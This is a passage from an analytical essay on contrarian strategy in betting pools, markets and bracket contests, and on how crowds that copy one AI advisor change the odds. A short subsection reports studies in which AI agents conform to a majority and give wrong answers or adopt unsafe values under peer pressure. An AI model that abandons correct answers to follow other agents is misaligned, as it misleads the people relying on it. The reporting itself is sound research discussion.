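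In Green and colleagues' model, naive bettors arrive early and spread their money to match the published morning-line odds. Professional bettors, who know the true chances, bet later and get a rebate from the track on everything they stake. Suppose the favourite in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning, the morning line implies 50%, and the takeout is 20%. The naive bettors divide their money evenly, so each $1 bet returns an average of 96 cents on the favourite and 64 cents on the longshot. Even though the forecast is wrong by ten percentage points and everyone else in the pool has believed it, a person who pays the full takeout can't expect to profit.

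A professional with a rebate can profit by betting on the favourite. By the model's formula, the track earns the most with a rebate of about 12.8%. Professionals then bet on the favourite until it returns 87.2 cents per dollar, when the rebate just covers their loss. The longshot's return rises to about 71 cents. The track collects the naive bettors' extra losses, because professionals compete away their own profit and pay the track a fee on every bet. Green and colleagues estimate that misleading morning lines raise some tracks' income by as much as 25%.

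The model closely predicts returns at different tracks, even with no parameters adjusted to fit them, but this doesn't prove that the morning line causes the bias. The officials who write the morning line are supposed to predict how people will bet, so a track's predictions might be compressed because its customers love longshots. Still, the example shows that a dissenter can be right about a shared error while the operator keeps most of the gain.

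### What late money reveals

At Japanese racetracks, horses that attracted a late rush of money have tended to be better bets. If crowds mostly followed bad advice, we would expect the opposite. Hanyu and colleagues tracked the odds at roughly five-minute intervals and found that nearly half of all the money arrived in the last five minutes. Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had fallen by 10% in that time returned about 3.4 percentage points more than those whose odds had not moved. Earlier movements showed no such pattern.

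In the two thirds of races with an odds update two minutes before the start, a 10% fall in a horse's odds after that update was associated with a return almost 15 points higher, although the estimate is imprecise. These results fit the theory that well-informed people bet late, partly to avoid giving away what they know. A contrarian who backed the horses that late bettors avoided would have done worse than average.

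The pattern doesn't offer an easy profit to followers of late money either. Bettors can't see the final odds until it is too late to act on them, and the movements they can see in time are much less informative. The returns are also still below break-even. According to the simplest regression, a bet on a horse that ends up paying ten times the stake would break even only if the horse's odds had fallen by almost half in the last five minutes.

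The same method could help detect crowding around an AI advisor. If late money increasingly came from people repeating one model's pick, late falls in the odds should start to coincide with lower returns. Hanyu and colleagues' race data end in 2023, and they analysed all the years together, so their results can't show whether this has begun.

### Competing with computer betting teams

Much of the late money in the United States comes from computer-assisted wagering teams, which use software to estimate each horse's chances and place many bets. Daily Racing Form (2026) reports that these teams generally account for 15% to 30% of the pools at many major tracks. Nearly all of them wait until the horses are being loaded into the starting gate, because they can then estimate how their own bets will change the payouts. Some have done extremely well; Green and colleagues cite a Bloomberg profile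 of the gambler Bill Benter, whose algorithm made nearly $1 billion in parimutuel pools.

These teams are likely to take the profit from AI followers before an ordinary contrarian can. They can see almost the whole pool, and a rebate lets them profit from smaller mistakes in the odds. With a 20% takeout, a team with a 10% rebate can profit once followers supply more than about 11% of the pool, compared with 20% for a bettor without a rebate. If several such teams compete, they will keep betting until the neglected horses return about 90p per £1. A contrarian without a rebate then loses 10% on average, even after correctly spotting that the favourite was overbet.

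Late betting also makes it hard for bettors to know what odds they will get. Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* describes the frustration of backing a horse at 5/2 and watching it win at 8/5. If that horse had a 35% chance of winning, the bet would have returned an average of $1.23 per $1 at the first odds but only 91 cents at the second. Contrarians are especially exposed to this, because the teams look for horses that seem neglected a few minutes before the start.

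The New York Racing Association has tried to limit these swings. Since July 2021 it has barred the teams from its win pools in the last two minutes before a race, and in February 2026 it barred them from its other pools in the last minute (TrueNicks, 2026). Their share of the money bet fell from 20–22% before the February change to 12% or 13% by late May, according to Daily Racing Form (2026). Past the Wire reports that an index of late swings in the pools for picking the first two finishers in order fell from 5.95 to 2.59.

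The fall in the index is good evidence that the teams caused much of the late movement. How much of their money has left is less clear, because some of it may now arrive through ordinary accounts, as Past the Wire points out. The limits should help an independent contrarian by making the displayed odds more reliable and by leaving more mispriced horses at the end. But steadier odds alone don't make a bet profitable, and the contrarian still pays the full takeout.

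## Herding and contrarian bets when earlier choices are visible

Racetrack bettors can watch the odds change as money comes in, so each bet can influence the people who bet later. A bet on a horse suggests that someone had a reason to back it, which encourages others to follow, but it also lowers the payout, which encourages them to back a different horse. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much independent evidence the earlier bets were based on.

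### Information cascades

Many choices reveal information without making the same choice worse for the next person. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients who turn down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. Banerjee modelled such choices in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in a separate paper that year.

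In the simplest model of herding, a new product is equally likely to be good or bad, and people decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each person has a private signal about the product, which in this example is right 75% of the time. They can also see what earlier people chose, but not those people's signals.

1. Ann follows her own signal. Suppose it is favourable, so she adopts.
2. Bob can infer Ann's signal from her choice. If his own signal is also favourable, he adopts. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he adopts.
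3. Carol knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Even if her own signal is unfavourable, the product still has a 58% chance of being good, so she adopts.
4. Carol would have adopted whatever her signal was, so her choice tells Dan nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also adopts, as does everyone after him.

Everyone from Carol onwards is in an information cascade, which means their best choice doesn't depend on their own evidence. With these numbers, a crowd of thousands settles on the right choice about 81% of the time, which is only slightly better than Ann alone. If people could see one another's evidence, a large crowd would almost always be right.

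Carol gains nothing herself by dissenting. If she follows an unfavourable signal, her chance of being right falls from 58% to 42%, although her choice would be useful to everyone after her. Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. In this example, anyone whose signal is right more than 81% of the time should follow it, and people who know how good that signal is will learn from the choice.

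### When following lowers the payout

In a betting pool, Carol would have a reason to use her own evidence, because the neglected choice pays more. *Parimutuel betting under asymmetric information* (Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer, 2008) compares the equilibria of pools in which everyone bets at once with those of pools in which people bet in turn. In an equilibrium, no bettor can gain by changing their own bet while the others keep to their strategies.

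If everyone bets at once, there is always an equilibrium in which each bettor backs the horse their own evidence favours. With enough bettors, it is the only equilibrium. If people bet in turn, that equilibrium disappears once there are enough betting periods, because someone will do better by ignoring their own evidence.

In an earlier version, by Koessler and Ziegelmeyer (2002), bettors can follow their own signal, follow earlier bettors or bet against the trend. The pool combines information well on average, but herding and contrarian betting can leave the odds badly wrong.

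Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues (2014), in *Congested Observational Learning*, studied a more general model in which a choice becomes less rewarding as more people make it. If the reward can fall far enough, a permanent herd is impossible, because someone will eventually switch to the neglected option, even if they are almost sure it is worse.

But later people learn something from a switch only if the decision to switch depends on the switcher's evidence. If everybody in that position would switch because of the crowding, whatever their evidence, the crowd can alternate between the two options forever without finding out which is better.

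Even a small penalty for choosing a popular option can greatly improve what a crowd eventually learns. In one example from Eyster and colleagues, each private signal is right two thirds of the time. With no penalty, the crowd never becomes more than 80% sure of either option. If each earlier choice of an option lowers its value by a tenth of the gain from being right, the crowd eventually becomes at least 96% sure of one option. If the penalty is a hundredth of that gain, the crowd becomes at least 99.6% sure, but takes longer because more people must make the same choice before anyone switches.

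Making a choice less rewarding as more people choose it can also encourage imitation. According to *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019), people need stronger evidence to make a choice that has become less rewarding, so later people have more reason to copy those who make it anyway. By this reasoning, a bet on a horse at short odds is a strong sign that the bettor knows something. The reasoning fails for people who back an AI's predicted winner regardless of the odds.

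### Two bets from one source

Suppose a race has two horses, A and B, that are equally good as far as the public knows. Three people each bet £1 in turn, and the track takes no cut. Each has a private signal that is right three times in four. The first two have bet on A, and the third has a signal for B.

If the first two people had separate signals, there are two signals for A and one for B. One signal on each side cancels out, leaving A with a 75% chance of winning. The third person's bet then returns 75p on average whichever side they choose. If they join the others on A and it wins, all three get their £1 back. If they back B and it wins, they take the whole £3, but B has only a 25% chance.

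Now suppose the first two people both copied one AI advisor, which is also right three times in four. There is then only one signal for A and one for B, so each horse has a 50% chance. A bet on A returns 50p on average and a bet on B returns £1.50. The odds and the third person's evidence haven't changed, but knowing that the first two opinions came from one source makes B clearly the better bet.

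The third person's own evidence still matters a great deal, as these average returns per £1 show:

| Third person's signal | Separate signals: bet on A | Separate signals: bet on B | Copied one AI: bet on A | Copied one AI: bet on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Favours A | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Someone with no evidence about the race can't profit from knowing that the others copied an AI, and someone whose evidence agrees with the AI should back A even though two people already have.

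If the third person has a signal for B, they can expect to profit from backing it as long as they thought beforehand that the chance of the first two both using the same AI was more than one in five. With a 20% takeout, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

People may not make this adjustment. In *Rational and Naive Herding*, Eyster and Rabin examine what happens if people assume that every earlier choice reflects only that person's own information. Such people would count the first few people's evidence repeatedly, once from their own choices and again from each later choice they influenced. They can become fully confident in a wrong answer and end up worse off on average than if they had not watched others. A bettor who treats two copies of one AI's advice as two independent opinions makes the same kind of mistake.

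These calculations treat the current odds as final. If later bets bring the pool to four on each horse, B pays £2 per £1 instead of £3. Later bettors' evidence will also tend to favour the winner, so B's payout is likely to fall most in the races that B wins. An early contrarian should therefore expect less than £1.50.

### A betting experiment in Strasbourg

In *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets* (2007), Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer also tested how people behave in such a pool. They selected their 128 participants from 176 recruits by testing who understood the rules.

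The bettors played in groups of eight, for 20 rounds. In each round, the computer put them in random order and one of two colours was randomly chosen to win. Each person in turn saw the current odds and a private signal that was right three times in four, then bet one token. Those who had picked the winning colour shared all eight tokens. There were three versions:

- In the first, people only placed bets.
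- In the second, another group watched the betting and stated how likely each colour was to win.
- In the third, the bettors themselves stated these probabilities throughout the round, as well as betting.

A proper scoring rule determined the pay for the stated probabilities, and nobody saw anyone else's.

Koessler and colleagues compared the bets with a rule much like the one in the three-person example. Under this rule, a bettor works out what signals the earlier bettors probably had, combines these with their own, and backs the colour with the higher expected return at the current odds. The rule matched between 81% and 87% of bets. It also did better than a simpler rule based only on a bettor's own signal and the odds, so the bettors seem to have treated earlier bets as evidence.

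Under the rule, people should sometimes ignore their own signal. If the first three people all back A, the next five should also back A, even if their own signals favor B. By the ninth bet, B would pay enough to make a signal for B worth following again, but these groups had only eight members.

In this experiment, a contrarian bet has a narrower meaning than elsewhere: it goes against both the crowd and the bettor's own signal. Someone who backs the less popular colour because their signal favours it doesn't count. The table shows how often people made each type of mistake, as a share of the occasions on which it was possible:

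| | Bets only | Watched by others | Bettors state probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian bets | 10.6% | 11.5% | 3.1% |
| Using one's own signal when the rule favours following | 58.5% | 41.8% | 38.6% |
| Following when the rule favours one's own signal | 22.1% | 29.5% | 34.4% |

When people didn't have to state probabilities, they often bet against the favourite with no evidence or too little to justify it. When they had to state them, contrarian bets almost disappeared and mistaken herding became more common, although the herding figures come from only about 100 occasions in each version.

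The final odds also became better forecasts. Without stated probabilities, the odds implied a probability that was, on average, 0.30 away from what someone who knew all eight signals would have given. This gap fell to 0.21 when bettors stated probabilities, but was still 0.28 when other people did. Each version had only four betting groups, but all four groups whose bettors stated probabilities combined their information better than any of the other eight.

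Koessler and colleagues suggest that stating a probability makes people think about how likely a longshot is to win, instead of how much it would pay. It may also help them recognise which earlier bets were informative. But the results also fit the simpler explanation that people made fewer costly mistakes. When Koessler and colleagues simulated bettors who made fewer such mistakes, contrarian bets fell sharply and mistaken herding could rise. In the version published in 2012, they offer another explanation, based on how many steps ahead people reason about one another.

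Writing down a probability before looking at the possible winnings is an easy precaution for anyone tempted to bet against an AI's followers.

### Trading against the market

A much larger experiment found similar behaviour in a market with prices. In *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* (2005), Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider recruited more than 6,400 people online to trade two imaginary assets. One would be worth ten units and the other nothing. Each person received a private tip, knew how reliable it was, and usually saw earlier trades or prices before deciding.

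In the main versions, a computer set each asset's price to reflect all earlier trades, assuming those traders had followed their tips. If they had, the price already reflected everything anyone could learn from the trades. A trader's only advantage was then their own tip, so they should always have followed it.

Drehmann and colleagues found no sign of herding, but people followed their tips only 50% to 70% of the time. In one version, people with a tip for asset A bought it about 85% of the time when it was cheap and about 50% of the time when it was expensive. These contrarian trades kept prices less extreme than the tips justified. The 267 McKinsey consultants in the study behaved much like everyone else, so inexperience with business decisions can't be the only reason for these trades.

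Opposing the market would make sense if earlier traders had mistakenly pushed the price too far. But if many people oppose the market for this reason, the price won't go too far. On average, people who followed their tips made money and those who didn't lost money. The one exception was that contrarians made an average profit of 0.9 units at very high or very low prices when people had to buy one asset or the other. When people could also choose not to trade, contrarians lost money even at those prices.

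Distrust of other traders can't fully explain this behaviour. In some versions, people could see everyone's earlier tips, so it didn't matter whether the earlier traders had been sensible. Even then, people followed their own tips only about 65% of the time.

Cipriani and Guarino (2005), in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, also found that people hardly ever herded when prices adjusted, but that some ignored their own information and traded against the market. Drehmann and colleagues report that in a comparable version of that experiment, about 65% of decisions were rational, and people chose not to trade in another 22%. In the remaining 13% or so, they traded against their own information.

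Cipriani and Guarino later repeated the test with finance professionals, in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. Some were contrarian when the price fully adjusted to earlier trades. In a second version, the professionals were uncertain whether there was any news about the asset, which can make herding rational. They then herded more, though less than the theory predicted, and contrarian trades disappeared.

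These experiments show that people often oppose a crowd for bad reasons. They don't show that people should ignore good independent evidence, and in the markets with adjusting prices the usual mistake was to abandon it. Every earlier trader also had a separate signal, so the crowd was better informed than one that had copied a single AI. Contrarian bets against a crowd that had copied one AI would lose less, but they would still need some evidence, as the three-person example shows.

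### How many racetrack bettors follow others

Researchers can't see each bettor's private evidence at a real racetrack, so they have to infer herding from the pattern of bets. In *Component Ratios of Independent and Herding Betters in a Racetrack Betting Market*, Mori and Hisakado (2010) studied how each horse's share of the bets approached its final value in 2,471 Japanese races in 2008.

If everyone bet independently, the average squared gap between a horse's current and final share would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of bets so far. In the data, it shrank in proportion to 1/*t*^0.488. Cutting the squared gap to a tenth therefore took about 110 times as many bets, rather than ten times as many.

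Mori and Hisakado explain this with a model of two kinds of bettor. Independent bettors back each horse with a probability equal to its true chance of winning, while herding bettors use its current share of the bets. Herding bettors repeat early chance errors in those shares, so the errors last longer. If a fraction *r* of bettors are independent, and *r* is below one half, the squared gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*^(2*r*). An exponent of 0.488 therefore implies that about 24% of bettors were independent.

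That estimate is rough because other things could also slow the process, such as news about the horses arriving during the day or differences between people who bet early and those who bet late. The pattern also held only for about the first 30,000 bets, after which the shares settled faster.

Even if three quarters of bettors herd, the odds may not be wrong enough for a contrarian to profit. In this model, herding bettors bet in proportion to the existing shares and don't favour any particular horse, so their influence averages out over many bets. AI followers who all back the same top pick would distort the odds much more.

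### AI agents that see one another's answers

AI systems can also herd if they see what other systems have answered. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) tested whether groups of AI agents would agree on one of two options when no information favoured either. It measured a "majority force", the tendency of an agent to adopt the more common opinion, which depended on the model's capability and the group's size. Each model had a critical group size above which agreement did not emerge, and for some of the most capable models this was larger than the groups in which people typically coordinate.

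Following the majority does no harm when neither option is better. But *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study's publication in *Science Advances*, describes two follow-up papers suggesting that the same tendency can lead models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values. Some models did very well on a simple visual test when they were alone but gave wrong answers under pressure from a majority.

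That test resembles the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which actors unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the real participants agreed with the actors about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. The people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment were likewise much more likely to keep a correct answer when one AI advisor disagreed with the rest.

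All the leading models tested in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) conformed to other participants' answers to some extent. They conformed strongly when the others' answer was close to their own and hardly at all when it was very different. Ten other participants often had no more influence than five, and in many cases less. The paper concludes that a few agents suggesting a series of small, plausible changes could move a model further than a large group pushing for a big one.

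If AI agents see one another's answers before giving their own, their agreement may reflect little more than the first few answers, as in an information cascade. A person who wants several AI opinions should therefore collect all the answers before showing any agent what the others said.

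## Contests in which only the top entries are paid

A parimutuel pool pays everyone who backed the winner, but many contests pay only the people who finish first or close to it. In an office pool on a basketball tournament, for example, each entrant predicts dozens of games, and the entrant with the best predictions wins most or all of the money. Someone with a good score wins nothing if enough other people score higher. Accepting a lower expected score can therefore make sense if it improves the chance of finishing first.

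### Changing one pick

Suppose a pool covers three games, each with a favourite that has a 70% chance of winning. The entry with the most correct picks wins the prize, and tied entries split it. Everyone else has asked the same AI advisor who is likely to win and has submitted the three favourites it named.

An entrant who picks the same three teams ties with everyone else whatever happens, and so gets 1/*n* of the prize in a pool of *n* entrants. An entrant who changes one pick finishes one point ahead of everyone if that game is an upset, and one point behind if it isn't. That entry wins the whole prize 30% of the time, however many people enter. The table shows the average share of the prize for each number of changed picks:

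| Picks changed | Expected score | 3 entrants | 4 entrants | 10 entrants | 100 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 33.3% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| One | 1.7 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Two | 1.3 | 23.0% | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.4% |
| Three | 0.9 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% |

Copying is better with three entrants, and changing one pick is better with four or more. In general, changing one pick beats copying if the number of entrants exceeds 1 divided by the chance of the upset. Against a 95% favourite, changing the pick is better only if there are more than 20 entrants.

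The advisor in this example makes no mistakes, and the dissenter knows nothing the others don't. The dissenter gains because the other entries are identical, so beating one means beating them all. One changed pick is enough to break the tie, and changing more only makes it harder to finish ahead.

A second dissenter reduces the gain. If the two change different games, each wins 25.5% of the prize on average: 21% from the cases where only their own upset happens, and half of the 9% where both happen. If they change the same game, they always tie with each other and get 15% each, which is still better than copying when there are ten entrants.

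The gain also depends on how alike the other entries are. Suppose a large crowd doesn't use the advisor, and each person independently picks each favourite with 70% probability. All eight possible sets of picks will appear, each roughly in proportion to its chance of being exactly right. Somebody always gets all three games right, and every set of picks earns the same on average, so dissent gains nothing.

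### Finding the highest expected score

Most of the research on such contests concerns March Madness, the US college basketball tournament. Sixty-four teams play six knockout rounds, 63 games in all. Organisers divide the teams into four regions and rank, or "seed", the teams in each region from 1 (the strongest) to 16. Entrants predict the winner of every game before the first one starts, and each set of predictions is called a bracket.

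*The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness* (Decary, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual scoring, in which a correct pick earns 1 point in the first round and the value doubles each round. Picking the champion therefore earns 32 points in the final alone, as many as picking all 32 first-round games correctly.

Kaplan and Garstka (2001), in *March Madness and the Office Pool*, worked out how to find the bracket with the highest expected score. They had entered such pools without success for more than a decade. Their method goes through the tournament round by round. For each game and each team that could win it, it adds up three things:

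- the best expected score from the earlier games on that team's side of the draw, if the entrant picks it to win them
- the best expected score from the other side
- the points for the game, multiplied by the team's chance of winning it

At the final, the method compares all 64 possible champions and then works backwards to recover the picks that go with the best one.

Kaplan and Garstka tested three ways of estimating teams' chances on 188 games from four tournaments in 1998 and 1999. The resulting brackets got between 108 and 111 games right, or about 58%. Picking the better seed every time got 106 right, so the estimates improved on it by only two to five games. Random picks would have got about a third right, because a pick in a later round is correct only if the team has also won all its earlier games.

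The method did better in a pool that gave extra points for picking weaker teams. One of the three versions would have won that pool in 1999, and two would have won it in 1998. But picking the better seeds would also have won in 1998, which suggests that the competition wasn't very strong.

Kaplan and Garstka recognised that an entrant might do better by choosing underrated teams, much as lottery players avoid popular numbers. They left this out because it requires predicting what other people will do. Niemi, Carlin and Alexander studied the question using three years of real entries. Kellermann (2007), in *March Madness*, summarises their finding that, in pools with no bonus for upsets, the bracket with the highest expected score may not have the best chance of winning because it is too similar to other entries.

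### Which teams other people overrate

*March madness?* (Metrick, 1996) compared the champions people picked in real NCAA basketball tournament pools with the teams' chances according to the betting market, and found that people tended to pick the favourites too often. At racetracks, by contrast, people usually bet too little on favourites.

Large internet pools publish their entrants' picks before the deadline, so anyone can look for overrated teams. Slate did this before the 2009 tournament, using computer ratings to estimate each team's chances. The table adds the 2015 favourite, Kentucky, with its share of picks on ESPN's site and its chance of winning according to the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight:

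| Team | Share of entrants naming it champion | Estimated chance | Chance divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 2009 | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.47 |
| Duke, 2009 | 3.8% | 7.7% | 2.03 |
| Kentucky, 2015 | 48% | 41% | 0.85 |

If picking the champion alone decided the pool, the last column would show an entry's expected winnings relative to the average, as in a parimutuel pool with no takeout. By that measure, Duke was the best pick of the three.

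The result of one tournament is almost no evidence of whether a strategy is good. North Carolina won in 2009, but that doesn't show that backing Duke was a bad strategy, since the bet would lose about 12 times in 13 even if the estimates were exactly right. The 2015 tournament went better for contrarians because Kentucky lost in the semi-finals. Niemi had told the Minnesota Daily (2015) that the contrarian method was "perfect for this year", although Kentucky was only slightly overrated according to the figures in the table.

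Identifying overrated teams also requires estimating their chances better than the crowd does. When a rating system's estimate differs from the public's, the public may have noticed something that isn't reflected in the ratings, such as an injury. An entrant who trusts a bad rating system will wrongly conclude that many teams are undervalued.

Unpopular picks in early rounds are much less useful. In 2009, just under 1% of entrants picked Morgan State to beat Oklahoma in the first round, while the computer ratings gave it a 9.2% chance. In a parimutuel pool with a 20% takeout, £1 on Morgan State would have returned more than £7 on average. In a bracket, the correct pick earns only one extra point, as Slate pointed out. If Oklahoma wins, the entrant also loses a strong team that could have scored in later rounds.

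Yet Tom Adams, who writes about bracket strategy, argues in *Significance* that people pick too many early upsets. He recommends picking a mildly surprising champion and the favourites in most or all of the other games. One reason is probability matching. People know that about a third of the games between fifth and twelfth seeds are upsets, so they try to predict which third. Always picking the fifth seed is right 65% of the time, while picking upsets at random in 35% of the games is right only 54.5% of the time. People seem to do no better than random at choosing which games will be upsets.

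Detailed knowledge of the sport can make this worse. Adams describes an experiment in which self-described basketball experts predicted third-round games from 1995 and 1996. Those who relied on intuition were right 70.4% of the time, and those who had to list reasons for their picks 65.2%, while the betting market's favourites won 78.1% of the games. The experiment covered only 16 games, but it suggests that a plausible story is a poor reason to depart from good odds.

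### Predicting what opponents will do

Clair and Letscher (2007), in *Optimal Strategies for Sports Betting Pools*, built a model that includes the other entrants' behaviour. Clair explains how it works in Scientific American's *How Much Math Do You Need to Win Your March Madness Pool?*:

1. Estimate each team's chance of beating every other team, from betting odds or computer ratings.
2. Use the published picks to estimate how often the public chooses each team in each round.
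3. Model each opponent's bracket as a series of biased coin flips based on those picks.
4. Look for the bracket with the highest expected return against these opponents.

Clair says that the scores of the simulated brackets are distributed almost exactly like those of real ones, even though nobody fills in a real bracket by flipping coins. The best brackets are very cautious in the first two rounds and never have a twelfth seed beating a fifth seed. They include one or two surprises among the last four teams, and a strong champion that isn't the heavy favourite.

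These picks improve the chance of winning a large internet pool by a factor of 100 to 1,000, by the model's estimate, but the chance remains small. ESPN's contest had about 11 million entries in 2015, so an average entry had a one in 11 million chance of winning. Even with a thousandfold improvement, an entrant would win only about once every 11,000 years.

The right amount of dissent depends on the number of entrants. Someone in a pool of 12 may win with conventional picks, as Slate notes, while someone in a pool of 100 has to take more risk. *How to Win Your March Madness Bracket With Analytics‑Driven Strategies* (Kobland, 2026) says the best strategy depends on both the number of players and the format. For example, bonus points for upsets reward unlikely picks directly, so entrants can worry less about what others pick.

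### Returns in a real pool

A simulation assumes that its estimates of the teams' chances and the opponents' picks are right. A back-test doesn't need those assumptions, because it scores the strategy's entries against real past ones. Suppose someone had added 100 computer-optimised brackets, at $5 each, to the same office pool every year from 2008 to 2017. The pool had about 200 other entries a year and paid prizes to the top four.

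These brackets would have made an average profit of $263 a year, or 53% of the money staked. They would have been about a third of all entries and won about half of the prize money. The simulations had predicted a somewhat higher profit of 72%.

The result is encouraging but imprecise. With only ten tournaments, a 95% confidence interval for the average return runs from about −4% to 109%. The back-test also does not deduct the 7% or 8% of the stakes that the real organisers kept for a doughnut party. Deducting it would reduce the return to just over 40%.

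The strategy lost money in two of the ten years, and the University of Connecticut won the tournament in both. Connecticut was the local team, and far more people in the pool had backed it than the national figures suggested. Better information about local loyalties would have shown that Connecticut was an even worse bet, so the strategy would have backed it less and lost more in those two years, even if it did better in the long run.

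Niemi's winnings were also uneven. He told Slate in 2009 that he had won three or four times what he had paid in entry fees over the years, but that much of it came from 2008. A contrarian in a pool with one big prize should expect many losing years, and has little way of knowing whether the strategy is bad or just hasn't won yet.

### Submitting several entries

Many contests let one person submit several entries. In the three-game pool, a person with two entries that change different games would win 51% of the time, compared with 30% if both changed the same game. Three entries, each changing a different game, would win 65.7% of the time. The entries work best if they succeed in different circumstances, so the person should coordinate them, which the two separate dissenters could not do.

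Brill, Wyner and Barnett (2023), in *Entropy-Based Strategies for Multi-Bracket Pools*, study how varied such entries should be. Their simplest model has 63 games, and every favourite has the same known chance of winning, for example 75%. Each entry picks each favourite with a fixed probability chosen by the entrant.

With a single entry, picking every favourite gives the highest expected score, about 47 games right. Picking each favourite 75% of the time would produce a realistic number of upsets, but mostly in the wrong places, and would get only about 39 games right. But with a very large number of entries, picking each favourite 75% of the time gives the best result. The real tournament will include about 16 upsets, and an entry with only favourites misses them all. Among many varied entries, one may get an unusually large number of upsets right.

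Brill and colleagues also conclude that people should vary their picks more when their opponents do. This seems to suggest that people should stay close to the favourites when everyone else follows the same AI, which is partly correct, since changing one pick in the three-game pool is better than changing two or three. But their advice understates the value of a small departure when many entries are identical, because their analysis counts a tie for first place as a success. By that measure, copying everyone else in the three-game pool would always succeed, although it pays only 1/*n* of the prize.

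They apply the same approach to the pick six, a bet on the winners of six horse races, and find that many well-chosen tickets can be very profitable. Much of that profit comes from $500,000 left over from earlier pools, which the example adds to the money from 25,000 opposing tickets at $1 each. If somebody always won, even an average ticket would collect about $21.

### One hundred entries for a million dollars

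Decary and colleagues tested their method on a real contest, a 2023 March Madness pool run by the betting company DraftKings. Each entry cost $100, and each person could submit up to 100 entries. The winner received $1 million, 80% of the prize money. There were 12,605 entries, and DraftKings kept so little that the average entry lost only 83 cents.

Their most successful method chooses the champions first and then works back to the first round. The share of entries in which it picks a team to reach a given round roughly matches the team's chance of getting that far. If a team has a 10% chance of winning the tournament, about ten of 100 entries name it champion. Decary and colleagues then made the method more cautious in early rounds and bolder in late ones. When it fills the remaining first-round games for a set of 100 entries, it picks only teams with at least a 45% chance of winning, but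 it sets no such minimum for the champion.

In simulations of the 2023 tournament, the 100 entries had a 2.2% chance of including the top score. Decary and colleagues compared them with the real entries of two leading professional bettors, which had chances of 1.83% and 1.58%. If all entries had been equally good, 100 entries would have had a chance of about 0.8%.

Decary and colleagues never submitted their entries. They also used the same estimates of the teams' chances to choose the entries and to simulate the results, which gives their method an advantage over bettors who relied on other estimates. To examine this advantage, they rescored the entries using two other sets of estimates. Ties count as a win for everyone involved, so the true value of the entries is somewhat lower than the 2.2% implies. Even at that rate, someone spending $10,000 a year would win about once every 45 years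 on average.

Their method maximizes the expected score of a person's best entry and ignores what opponents pick, which can reduce the person's winnings. In the three-game pool, a person with two entries gets the highest expected best score, 2.4, by picking all three favourites in one entry and changing one pick in the other. But if the pool has ten entries and the other eight pick all the favourites, that pair wins only about 38% of the prize on average. Changing one pick in each entry, in different games, wins 51%, because eight entries already pick all the favourites.

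### Fantasy sports

Daily fantasy sports raise the same problem with athletes instead of teams. Entrants pick a line-up of real athletes and score points based on how those athletes perform. Decary and colleagues describe two ways to choose several line-ups. Hunter and colleagues (2016) repeatedly pick the line-up with the highest expected score, while limiting how many athletes it shares with earlier ones. Haugh and Singal (2021) also model which athletes opponents will choose, and use this to estimate the score needed to win money.

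Opponents' choices matter because an entrant needs to outscore them, and line-ups that share players tend to do well or badly together. Suppose two line-ups have normally distributed scores with expected values of 95 and 100 and standard deviations of 20. The weaker line-up wins about 29% of the time if the scores have a correlation of 0.9, and about 43% of the time if they are unrelated.

Against a single opponent, the stronger line-up does better when the two are similar. Someone with a real advantage at one position should therefore be reluctant to take unrelated risks, because luck elsewhere could cancel the advantage. In a large contest, however, even a strong entrant usually needs some luck that the others don't share, which is a reason to differ from them. Forecasting contests with a single prize create the same incentive, which can tempt people to exaggerate their forecasts.

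### When opponents adapt

All these strategies work only if opponents keep picking badly. The Minnesota Daily says Carlin and Niemi lost their edge once their method was available online. The office-pool back-test suggests that publishing a method doesn't entirely remove its edge, because most of the test's ten years came after several of these methods had been published. But publication in a statistics journal may not have changed how people in one office filled in their brackets. An AI advisor that gave everyone the same contrarian advice could have a much larger effect on their picks.

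In a large three-game pool where everyone else picks the favourites, backing one particular upset stops being an advantage once 30% of entrants do it. If the dissenters each change one pick and are spread evenly over the three games, the advantage lasts until almost two thirds of entrants dissent. Recommending the same contrarian champion to everyone would therefore stop helping much sooner than recommending a variety of picks.

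Copying a whole bracket is also worse than copying only the champion, because people who share a champion can still beat one another on other games. Suppose 20 people in a pool of 100 submit the same AI-generated bracket, and the other 80 submit different ones. Even if the AI's bracket is three times as likely to win as each of the others, it finishes first only about 3.6% of the time. Each of its 20 users gets about 0.18% of the prize on average, while everyone else gets about 1.2%. A tie-breaker, such as guessing the total score in the final, would decide which of the 20 gets paid but wouldn't raise their average winnings.

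The published percentage of people who picked each team may not reveal this kind of copying. Imagine a large three-game pool in which each favourite has a 70% chance of winning. If 40% of people submit the AI's three favourites and the other 60% toss a coin for each game, each favourite gets 70% of the picks, just as it would if everyone chose it independently with a probability of 70%. In the independent crowd, no set of picks is better than any other. In the crowd with the AI users, an entry with three favourites earns 72% of the average entry's winnings, while an entry with two favourites and one upset earns almost twice the average. A contrarian would need to see complete entries to tell the two crowds apart.

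## When dissent helps the group and when it helps only the dissenter

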